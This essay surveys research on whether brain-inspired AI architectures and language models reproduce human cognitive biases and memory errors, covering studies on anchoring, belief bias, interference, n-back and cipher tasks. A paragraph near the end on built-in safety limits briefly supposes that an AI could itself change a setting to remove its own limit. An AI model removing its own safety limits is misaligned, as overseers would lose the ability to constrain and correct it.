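MAP's modules are separate conversations with an unchanged language model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built modules into the model itself. They copied each layer of a small language model four times and gave each copy, called an expert, the role of a brain network.

The Language expert corresponds to regions that respond to words but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. The Logic expert corresponds to a network that becomes more active as a task gets harder. The Social expert takes its role from regions people use to reason about what others believe and want, and the World expert from a network involved in remembering and imagining events. In every layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

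The four copies start out identical, so their roles come from training. AlKhamissi and colleagues first had a language model label the sentences in 3,055 worked examples as language, logic, social or world knowledge, and trained each expert on its own sentences. They then trained the router to choose among the experts. Finally, they trained the whole network on 939,000 ordinary examples, without specifying which expert to use. The experts largely kept their roles through this much larger round of training.

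Ablations confirmed the experts' roles. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell sharply without the Logic expert but rose slightly without the Social expert, which had apparently been interfering. Removing the Language expert hurt performance on every benchmark. The researchers also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate networks in the brain. The test for difficult reasoning identified the Logic expert, but the one for social reasoning worked less well. The language test identified the Language expert in the early layers and the World expert in the later ones, so the experts' names only roughly match their functions.

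To test whether the assigned roles helped, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two other models on the same data, one with four experts per layer but no assigned roles and one with an undivided network. The model with brain-like roles matched or beat the one without them on reasoning benchmarks. The gains were clear when the base model had one billion weights, but with three billion the differences were significant only on some benchmarks.

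They also compared the models with people, using CogBench, which takes ten measures of behaviour from seven psychology experiments. If s is a model's score on one measure, where random choice scores 0 and people score 1, its similarity to people is

1 − |s − 1| ÷ max(1, s)

A model has a similarity of 0.5 if it shows either half as much of a tendency as people do (s = 0.5) or twice as much (s = 2). On average over the ten measures, the one-billion-weight model with brain-like roles was closer to people than either of the other two.

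Part of that similarity may consist of human faults. AlKhamissi and colleagues' measures include optimism bias (learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones), temporal discounting (valuing a reward less the longer it takes to arrive) and risk taking. A model with no more optimism bias than random choice would score 0 for similarity on that measure, although most engineers would prefer a model without the bias. The average can't show whether a model became more biased or came closer to people in some harmless way, such as how often it explores new options.

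Nor does the comparison show that the brain's division is special. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that their method would work with any meaningful division, such as one by language or technical subject. A model with four experts for law, medicine, cooking and sport, say, would be a useful control. If it came equally close to human behaviour, specialisation in general would explain the result. (Networks can also specialise without any assigned roles, as the face and object networks did.)

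A model can come to resemble particular brain regions more closely without borrowing anything from how they are built, so a likeness to brain activity would not settle the matter either. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared expert language models for different kinds of thinking with recordings from the matching brain regions. In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the matched experts ranked above chance at predicting activity in their own regions, and in 12 the result was statistically significant. But one of the methods created the experts by prompting an ordinary language model, which leaves its architecture unchanged.

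### Did a brain-like hierarchy solve the puzzles?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) borrows more of the brain's way of working. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, began with the observation that higher areas of the cortex process information more slowly than lower ones, and that signals loop back so that the brain can refine an answer. They built a slow network for overall strategy and a fast one for detailed work. Each has an internal state, which it updates as follows:

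new fast state = f(old fast state, slow state, puzzle)

new slow state = g(old slow state, fast state), once every T steps

If T is 3 and the model runs for two cycles, the fast network updates six times, and the slow one updates after the third and sixth steps. This schedule is meant to stop the model from settling too early. Recurrent networks often reach a stable state after a few steps, and further steps then change almost nothing. In HRM, each slow update restarts the fast network's work from a new starting point.

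HRM has no realistic neurons, and Wang and colleagues say its two levels do not correspond to particular brain rhythms. It started from random weights and trained on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, without any human writing.

With only 27 million weights, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. HRM also solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles on which language models scored 0%. These comparisons favour HRM because it was trained on the kinds of puzzle in the tests, while the language models were general-purpose. The language models are also old now.

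ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, investigated what drove HRM's score. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses of HRM suggest that its gains may come largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, rather than from the explicit hierarchy.

The Tiny Recursive Model supports that reading. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as a single network with 7 million weights, about a quarter of HRM's size. The model starts with a rough answer and a set of internal notes. It revises the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. It can repeat this up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

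A model without separate high-level and low-level networks can therefore do at least as well as HRM. But the Tiny Recursive Model still shares some structure with the brain. It is recurrent, and it updates its notes more often than its answer, so it has both a fast process and a slow one. The result is mainly evidence against the need for two separate networks, and even that is uncertain because the two models differ in other ways too.

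HRM's way of deciding when to stop is more informative about human biases than these puzzle scores, which would not reveal any. Wang and colleagues took the idea from people, who answer some questions automatically and think longer about others. After each pass, HRM estimates the value of stopping and of continuing. In training, stopping earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Continuing carries no penalty, but the number of passes is limited.

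HRM's designers borrowed the brain's flexible thinking time but not its penalty on effort. According to Lieder and Griffiths, that penalty is why people anchor. HRM might still stop too early if its estimate of its answer is wrong, but nothing in its design favors keeping an error that it predicts another pass would remove.

### A predictor that sees movement in a still picture

None of these systems clearly acquired a human fault from the brain. The closest case is PredNet, a recurrent network that predicts the next frames of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, a theory of the cortex in which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself. PredNet leaves out most of the cortex's biology, and its designers built it to predict videos, not to fall for illusions.

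In the Rotating Snakes illusion, coloured rings in a still picture seem to turn. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) describes how Watanabe and colleagues tested the neural network PredNet on it in 2018. They trained the network on first-person videos recorded by visitors to an amusement park. When they showed it the picture, it predicted that the rings would rotate in the same direction that people see. It predicted no motion in a version with the colours swapped, which does not create the illusion in people either.

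Predictive coding offers a simple explanation for why some still pictures seem to move. Some patterns of light and dark usually mean that something is moving. When a still picture contains one, the brain may predict motion strongly enough to override the signal from the eyes. The prediction is normally useful, so the illusion would be a side effect of a good method rather than a design flaw. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* adds to the evidence by describing new patterns, generated with predictive networks, that also fool people.

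But the illusion has other possible explanations. According to *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023), people see the strongest rotation when their eyes jump from one point to another. PredNet has no eyes to move, so a different mechanism may produce its error. In the same study, the network's illusory motion was inconsistent. If a predictive design does not reliably produce the error, the design alone cannot explain it, and chance or the training videos may matter too.

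The training videos are a plausible cause of PredNet's error because the camera moved with the person carrying it. Almost any network trained on them might learn that certain patterns of light and dark tend to shift. The error would then come from the videos rather than from PredNet's architecture, which was based on a theory of the brain.

### Finding the cause

To show that a borrowed mechanism causes a fault, researchers need to compare two systems that were trained the same way on the same data and differ only in that mechanism. Thamma and Heilbron came close to this with pairs of language models that differed only in whether their memory faded.

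A similar experiment could settle the question about PredNet. Researchers could train PredNet and an ordinary network of about the same size on videos from either a moving or a fixed camera, then compare them. The percentages in the table are invented. They show the share of trained networks that would predict rotation in the still picture under each of three possible explanations.

| Network and training videos | Predictive coding is the cause | Moving camera is the cause | Both are necessary |
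|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, moving camera | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive coding, fixed camera | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary network, moving camera | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Ordinary network, fixed camera | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three explanations predict 80% in the top row, the only situation that Watanabe and colleagues tested. Their predictions differ in the other rows.

The researchers would also have to train each network several times, because random starting weights can affect what a network learns. Suppose they trained ten matched pairs and the illusion was stronger with predictive coding in every pair. If the mechanism made no difference, this would happen in about one in a thousand experiments (1 ÷ 2¹⁰).

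Removing a mechanism to test whether it causes a human-like error is less informative when the mechanism also affects general ability. A planner without its Monitor breaks more rules, but a bad enough planner makes more mistakes of almost every kind. Researchers should check whether removing the mechanism changes the human-like error more than other errors, or compare versions that are equally good at the main task. They can also vary the mechanism's strength. If an error grows steadily as memory fades faster, fading is a more likely cause than some accidental difference between two programs.

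MAP's ablations hold GPT-4 constant, so they are good evidence of what each module contributes to planning. AlKhamissi and colleagues' controls hold the data constant and change the experts' roles, though they also change the order of training. But both systems build on language models trained on human writing, and the models could have learned human-like errors from it. HRM would allow a cleaner test. Its designers could add a small penalty for each pass and measure whether its answers shifted towards its starting guess, as people's estimates shift towards an anchor.

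### Would programmers leave the faults out?

PredNet suggests why programmers might knowingly keep a human fault, though the argument for an AI without human failings assumes they would not choose to copy one. Suppose an assumption about motion improves the prediction of one frame in ten and spoils one in ten thousand. An engineer who wants accurate video prediction would keep the assumption and accept the resulting illusion, unless the rare mistakes were dangerous or another method worked as well without them.

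Others, such as Fabi and Hagendorff, want some human biases in AI because they can help a system learn from little data. Programmers who choose a bias for this purpose would have no reason to keep it once they had more data or a better inductive bias.

Programmers who want to explain or predict human behavior have a more lasting reason to model human faults. A model of human reading should slow down where readers do, and a driving system should allow for pedestrians who misjudge a car's speed. The driving system doesn't have to make the same mistake, because it can use a separate model of pedestrians' mistakes while measuring the car's own speed accurately.

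Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss a related case, the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't human, so it might have to pause or make a deliberate mistake. Journalists have called such mistakes "artificial stupidity". They make a machine look human without making it less capable, since it could still multiply the numbers correctly.

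Trazzi and Yampolskiy's safety proposal therefore requires real limits. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes their goal as an AI that has general intelligence but is at most as capable as an average person. This would be hard to achieve with a few restrictions borrowed from the brain. An AI that could hold only seven digits in working memory could write longer numbers down, as people do. A thousand copies of an AI with average human abilities could together far exceed the human range.

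Copying some human biases would also be a poor way to make an AI safer. An overconfident AI might take risks that a better-calibrated one would avoid, and an AI with confirmation bias might ignore signs that it had misunderstood its instructions. Limiting memory or speed restricts what a system can do, whereas a bias may leave its abilities largely intact and cause it to make more mistakes.

Marcus, by contrast, advises copying only the mind's strengths, and MAP and HRM are modest examples of this approach. MAP gained a rule checker without a human dislike of effort, and HRM gained flexible thinking time without a penalty for each step. These results don't show that every strength can be separated so easily from its faults, because both designs borrowed broad ideas and left out nearly all of the brain's machinery. PredNet's designers followed a specific theory of how the cortex works, and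 theirs is the system that may have inherited a human error.

Marcus and the advocates of built-in limits also need different architectures. Marcus would like faults that a programmer can remove without damage, such as the forgetting controlled by ACT-R's decay setting. A safety limit controlled by a setting would be fragile, because anyone who could change the setting, perhaps including the AI, could remove the limit. A limit that the system's abilities depend on would be harder to remove, but the designers would have to accept any errors it caused.

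## Why do language models make human-like errors without a human-like brain?

PredNet's designers followed a theory of the cortex. The designers of language models borrowed much less from the brain, yet their models also anchor on irrelevant numbers and mix up similar items in memory. Some human-like errors must therefore have a cause other than the brain's organisation.

Unlike a brain, a Transformer keeps the whole text available, passes information through its layers in only one direction, and normally stops learning once training ends. It also has no counterpart to the chemicals that change how neurons respond with sleep, hunger and mood.

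### Four possible causes

Suppose a model reads a large, irrelevant number and then overestimates a price, as many people would. It may have learned this from human text. People who have just heard a large number often write a high estimate, and a network that predicts their writing well will reproduce the pattern.

The habit could also come from tuning. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then usually train it on instructions with suitable responses (instruction tuning) and on people's judgements of which response is better (preference tuning). If the judges had anchored on the number themselves, they would tend to prefer responses close to it.

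The error might also come from a limit of the network. The number remains in the text, and the network might be unable to keep it from affecting the calculation, whatever its training examples were like. Or the problem may be hard for any learner. When a system knows little about a price, a number someone has just mentioned is often a useful hint, and a system that has learned to use such hints will sometimes use a worthless one.

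Each of these causes implies different test results. An error that came from the training text should weaken when the text changes, and an error from tuning should be weaker or absent before tuning. An error caused by the network's design should persist when the training data changes but disappear in a network with a different design. If the error comes from the problem itself, every kind of learner should make it until it gets more data or more time. Several causes can contribute to the same error.

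### Pretraining or tuning?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to find out where biases arise. They tuned each pretrained model on its own data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, producing 12 tuned models.

They then measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. In an anchoring test, for example, the neutral version asks what share of something to allocate to a purpose, and the other first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. A score of 0 means the extra question made no difference. Positive scores, up to 1, mean it moved the answer in the direction expected of people, and negative scores mean it moved the answer the other way.

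A model's 32 scores form a profile, and the distance between two profiles measures how differently the models err. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer than models with different pretraining (an average distance of 1.183 against 1.327). Models with the same tuning data were only about 4% closer than models with different tuning data (1.235 against 1.282). The grouping by pretraining was statistically significant, but the grouping by tuning data was significant only when the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario.

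Both effects were small, but pretraining clearly mattered more. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so part of the gap between them could come from the network. The text is a likelier cause, because Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike in design. They did not vary the text itself, so they could not tell which of its features matter.

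Tuning still had a large effect on particular errors, such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. With invalid arguments, OLMo's bias score rose from 0.00 before its original tuning to 0.53 afterwards, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. With valid arguments, tuning moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, OLMo's to −0.32 and T5's to 0.50.

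Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which tuning then brings out. A simpler possibility is that a model without instruction tuning follows the question so poorly that its answers are close to random, and random answers score about zero whatever the model has learned.

The experiment did not cover preference tuning, and the evidence on its effect is indirect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) notes that Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found intuitive errors in early GPT models that weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT on human preferences, but it had also made other changes. If preference tuning contributed, it reduced human-like errors instead of adding them, perhaps because people comparing two answers often prefer the correct one even when they would have made the error themselves.

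### Believable conclusions

Belief bias shows how a model could learn a human error from text that contains no errors. All roses need water, and all flowers need water, but it does not follow that all roses are flowers. People find this mistake harder to spot than the same mistake in an argument that concludes that all roses are fish.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and language models on three kinds of logic problem: judging whether an argument is valid, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the Wason selection task, in which a person picks the cards to turn over to check a rule. Models and people both answered more accurately when the content of the problem supported the logically correct answer.

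Language models could have learned to favor believable conclusions without copying people's bad arguments. Even in a flawless encyclopedia, the claim that roses are flowers appears more often than the claim that roses are fish, so a network trained to predict its text would assign a higher probability to the believable conclusion.

The tendency can also be useful to any reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 60% of arguments for believable conclusions are sound, compared with 2% of arguments for absurd ones, and that a reasoner judges 90% of arguments correctly. An argument that seems sound to this reasoner is sound 93% of the time when the conclusion is believable, but only 16% of the time when it is absurd. Distrusting absurd conclusions therefore works well in everyday life, but it leads to errors in logic tests, where the only question is whether the conclusion follows from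 the premises.

Training on human text does not make models resemble the average person in every respect. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared models' moral values with those of a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from the people and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. The study measured values rather than errors, but its result makes it less likely that a model automatically becomes more like a typical human as it gets better at predicting human text.

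### What Centaur adds

Centaur's makers deliberately made a language model's choices more human by tuning it. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights has 64 million entries. The correction could consist of two strips of 8,000 by 8 numbers each, or 128,000 numbers in total, which is 0.2% as many as in the table. The computer multiplies the strips together to get a change for every entry.

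Centaur therefore has the architecture of an ordinary language model, and its human-like choices come from what it learned. But Centaur can't show whether pretraining or tuning matters more. Llama had already trained on a vast amount of human text, which may be the only reason a small correction from tuning was enough.

Centaur's developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal representations became more closely aligned with human behaviour during training. But a network that learns to predict people's choices has to represent whatever helps predict them. It doesn't have to do this the way people do, as Centaur's memory for 256 digits suggests.

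### When old information gets in the way

A nurse who records a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125 may later remember 128 as the latest reading. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models an extreme version of the nurse's task. The models ranged from one with 0.6 billion weights to the leading commercial systems of the time. Each model read a stream of entries in 46 categories, such as "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer", and then had to give the last entry for every category. Each category received between 3 and 400 entries in mixed order, so the longest streams had 18,400 entries.

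Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of entries per category doubled:

accuracy = a − b × log₂(entries per category)

For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with 4 entries and loses 12 percentage points with every doubling would be right 71% of the time with 16 entries and 23% with 256. Under moderate interference, the wrong answers were mostly older entries from the same category, but under very heavy interference, the models increasingly gave words that had not appeared.

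The number of categories a model had to track mattered more than the length of the text. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only the number of categories. Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly almost every time with two categories, but less than 5% of the time with 46. Larger models resisted interference better, but the amount of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

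Interference impairs recall in both people and the models, but in different ways. Wang and Sun cite research in which people's recall worsens and then levels off, possibly because people actively break the link between a cue and its old answer. An instruction to disregard earlier information can also help people, but it hardly helped the models.

### Finding a letter and using it

Wang and Sun conclude that limited resistance to interference is inherent in Transformers. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives reason to doubt this, using the n-back task. People see one letter at a time and report whether it matches the letter a set number of places back, such as two. They do worse as the distance grows, and they are most likely to make mistakes on lures, where the current letter matches one next to the letter they should be comparing it with.

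Gong found the same pattern in 15 older language models with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. At a distance of two, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of the lures next to the right position, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. Its overall sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart its responses to matches and non-matches lie, relative to their spread. If half the letters were matches and the spread followed a bell curve, the best possible share of correct answers would be

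Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The typical d′ fell from 2.57 at a distance of one to 0.52 at a distance of six, which corresponds to a fall from about 90% correct to about 60%.

Every letter stays in the text, so forgetting can't explain the errors. The network might look in the wrong place, because a letter's share of the attention depends on how its score compares with the others:

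share = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) for all letters

If the right letter scores 3 and its two neighbours score 2 each, it gets 58% of the attention. Doubling all three scores raises its share to 79%. If imprecise attention caused the errors, doubling the scores should reduce them. Alternatively, the network's attention might be on the right letter while information about other letters still affects its decision.

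Gong tested both explanations by changing the networks' internal activity. Sharpening the most important attention components raised d′ by only 0.05 in the typical case. Removing half of the information about which letters the others were raised it by 0.60, and it helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. The largest model's d′ for letters three places back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, equivalent to going from 79% to 95% correct. (This is an experiment and not a practical remedy, since it requires knowing in advance which letter is the right one.)

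Attention was also on the right letter in most cases where a model missed a real match. When a model mistook a lure for a match, its attention was usually on the lure, but the network's activity encoded that the lure was in the wrong place. A simple classifier applied to that activity identified 95% of these lures correctly at a distance of two, so the information was present but had little effect on the models' answers.

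Gong then trained small Transformers only on n-back. With two layers and a suitable position encoding, they had a d′ of at least 6.4 at every distance, equivalent to more than 99.9% correct. The architecture can therefore do the task almost perfectly. The older language models fell short because of what they had learned, perhaps because weights that serve many purposes are more prone to interference. Wang and Sun's task is different and much longer, but a network's poor performance after general training is weak evidence of what its architecture can do.

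### Newer models remember too well

Current models no longer show ordinary human memory limits. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, recalling stories, finding routes on a map from memory, and keeping track of who had moved to which city. The models scored nearly perfectly on all ten. Every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88.

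The ten tasks included n-back with distances of up to three, and some of the models were no larger than those that failed Gong's version. Gong's sequences contained deliberate lures, which may explain part of the difference. The results are easier to reconcile with those of Wang and Sun, because following a few people between cities involves far less interference than tracking hundreds of entries in 46 categories.

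Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, so that a simulated student, for instance, would not remember every word of a lesson. Telling the models to act like human participants did not change their scores on a digit task at all. The researchers had more success with a structural change, which gave each model a store with room for four notes and made it answer from the notes alone. One model's similarity to people on the digit task rose by 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models did not always forget the same things as people.

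Current models don't have human memory limits unless a programmer adds them, as expected from the argument for an AI without human failings. Systematic errors have been harder to remove.

### Errors that come from predicting words

Language models also fail at some tasks that people find simple. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted several of these failures from how the models are trained. A network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

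"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 is more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. One task used simple ciphers, in which each letter stands for the letter a fixed number of places earlier in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

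The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode by hand. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence containing the phrase "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

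Probability theory shows why a text predictor would do this. For a given input, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to

P(input given the answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the coded letters favour an unusual word over a common one by 20 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in text. Combined, these make the common word five times as likely, so a system that chooses words in proportion to their probability will pick it 83% of the time. Weighing word frequency this way is sensible when reading smudged handwriting, where the letters are uncertain. But in a cipher the letters determine the answer, so a system that decodes them reliably should ignore how common the word is.

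The same bias toward likely text could explain why models accept believable conclusions too readily. If so, this bias causes both an error that people make and one that they don't, so a model can resemble people on one test without resembling them in general.

McCoy and colleagues compare these failures with back pain. Humans inherited a spine that evolved for walking on four legs, and walking upright strains it. AI developers also adapt an old design to a new job when they turn a text predictor into a problem solver. Although the resulting systems don't share the brain's evolutionary history, they are still shaped by their origins in text prediction.

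Developers train reasoning models, a further adaptation of the same design, to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did about as well on rare versions of most tasks as on common ones. But when the researchers made the sorting task harder, it sorted words into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

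o1-preview was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word (100% and 99.9% accuracy), but it wrote far more text before answering when it had to use the second letters, which is the rarer task. The extra text revealed a difficulty that the accuracy scores did not show. Training for reasoning had taught the model to work around its earlier bias toward common tasks without removing that bias.

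### Which biases survive in reasoning models?

People can sometimes correct a hasty judgement by thinking longer. Kraishan tested whether more thinking also reduces the biases of seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used five management scenarios for each of six biases, from a benchmark that Itzhak and colleagues had also used, and the same scoring method. With 11 possible answers, a score of 0.1 means irrelevant information moved the average answer by one option.

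| Bias | Average score | Pattern across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Human direction in all |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.04 | Close to zero, mixed directions |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing choice) | −0.07 | Opposite direction in all |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | Opposite direction in all |
| Framing | −0.34 | Opposite direction in all |
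| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than gains) | −0.59 | Opposite direction in all |

Only anchoring and the reversed framing effect were statistically reliable across the five scenarios. The other reversals were consistent across models but varied too much between scenarios to be reliable.

A reversed bias is not always a mistake. Many people would refuse a bet with an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100, although it gains $10 on average. Kraishan points out that a system that chose the option with the highest average payoff would produce the negative score for loss aversion. A reversed framing effect is still a mistake, because changing only the description should not change the answer.

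Thinking before answering made no reliable difference to the size of the models' biases. Reasoning models had slightly larger biases than matched models without reasoning (by 0.03 on average), but chance could explain the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5's biases were the same size whether it wrote nothing before answering or an average of about 600 tokens. The test provides weaker evidence about very long reasoning, because GPT-5.1 never averaged more than about 120 tokens however much Kraishan allowed, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any scenario.

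The models thought more and stayed just as close to the anchor, which counts against the idea that they anchor to save effort, as people may do. Asking them to restate the question's numbers before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

Kraishan had no human participants, so the scores show only whether a model moved in the direction expected of people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares models with people directly. Six models had to answer as particular people would, and they reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that experiments had found in a human sample.

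Five of the six models reversed the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. In a game like the one with two levers, every model chose the option that paid most often, compared with 30% of people. Although these models had been asked to imitate people, they failed to reproduce many human errors.

Newer models can be more human-like than older ones. DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced seven effects, and the later V4-Flash reproduced 11. Saying that "language models share human biases" is too general to be useful, because whether they do depends on the bias, the model and how the researchers ask.

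### Can the tests be trusted?

Some classic tests are so famous that they are probably in a model's training data. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Because the internet is full of explanations of this puzzle, a model may give the right answer from memory, which would hide a tendency to make such errors. It could also repeat "10 cents" because so many articles mention it, without sharing the intuition that leads people to that answer.

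New scenarios reduce the risk that a model has already seen the tests in training. Kraishan and Itzhak et al. both used a benchmark of 30,000 tests, far more than the classic literature contains. But it has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it. A model might also recognise a new scenario as a bias test and overcorrect. Kraishan considers this a possible reason for the reversals but did not test it.

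Wording and scoring can also change the result. The benchmark's creators reported biases in the same direction as people's, while Kraishan found mostly the opposite biases with scenarios from the same collection. Kraishan tested newer models, which may explain the difference, but also used only 30 scenarios and averaged ten answers to each question. Wang and Sun's results are more robust to changes in the prompt, because accuracy still fell in the same way when they rephrased the instructions or had the model explain the task first.

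Averages can also make a model look more human than it is. Suppose half of a group of people score 20 out of 100 on a memory test and the other half score 80. A model that always scores 50 matches their average but resembles none of them. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. Here every score would have to move 30 points, so the similarity is 0.7, whereas comparing only the averages would give 1. Ying and colleagues recommend that researchers collect answers from real people and compare the errors, uncertainty and spread of those answers with the model's, not just the average.

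Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, the mechanism behind them could be different. Ying and colleagues follow the neuroscientist David Marr in separating the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two systems can match at one of these levels and differ at the others. Behavioural tests mainly concern the first level, whereas the claim that an AI has a human-like architecture concerns the other two.

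Gong's experiments come closer to the procedure because they change what happens inside the network. They suggest that the older models resembled people in one respect, since many psychologists also attribute human errors on n-back to interference. None of the studies described here tested anchoring this way. Researchers could weaken the network's representation of the anchor after it has processed the question, leave everything else in place, and see whether the estimate moves towards the neutral answer. If it did, the anchor would be interfering with the calculation. If the estimate stayed where it was, the model might have used the anchor as a hint while processing the question and already changed which answers it treated as reasonable.
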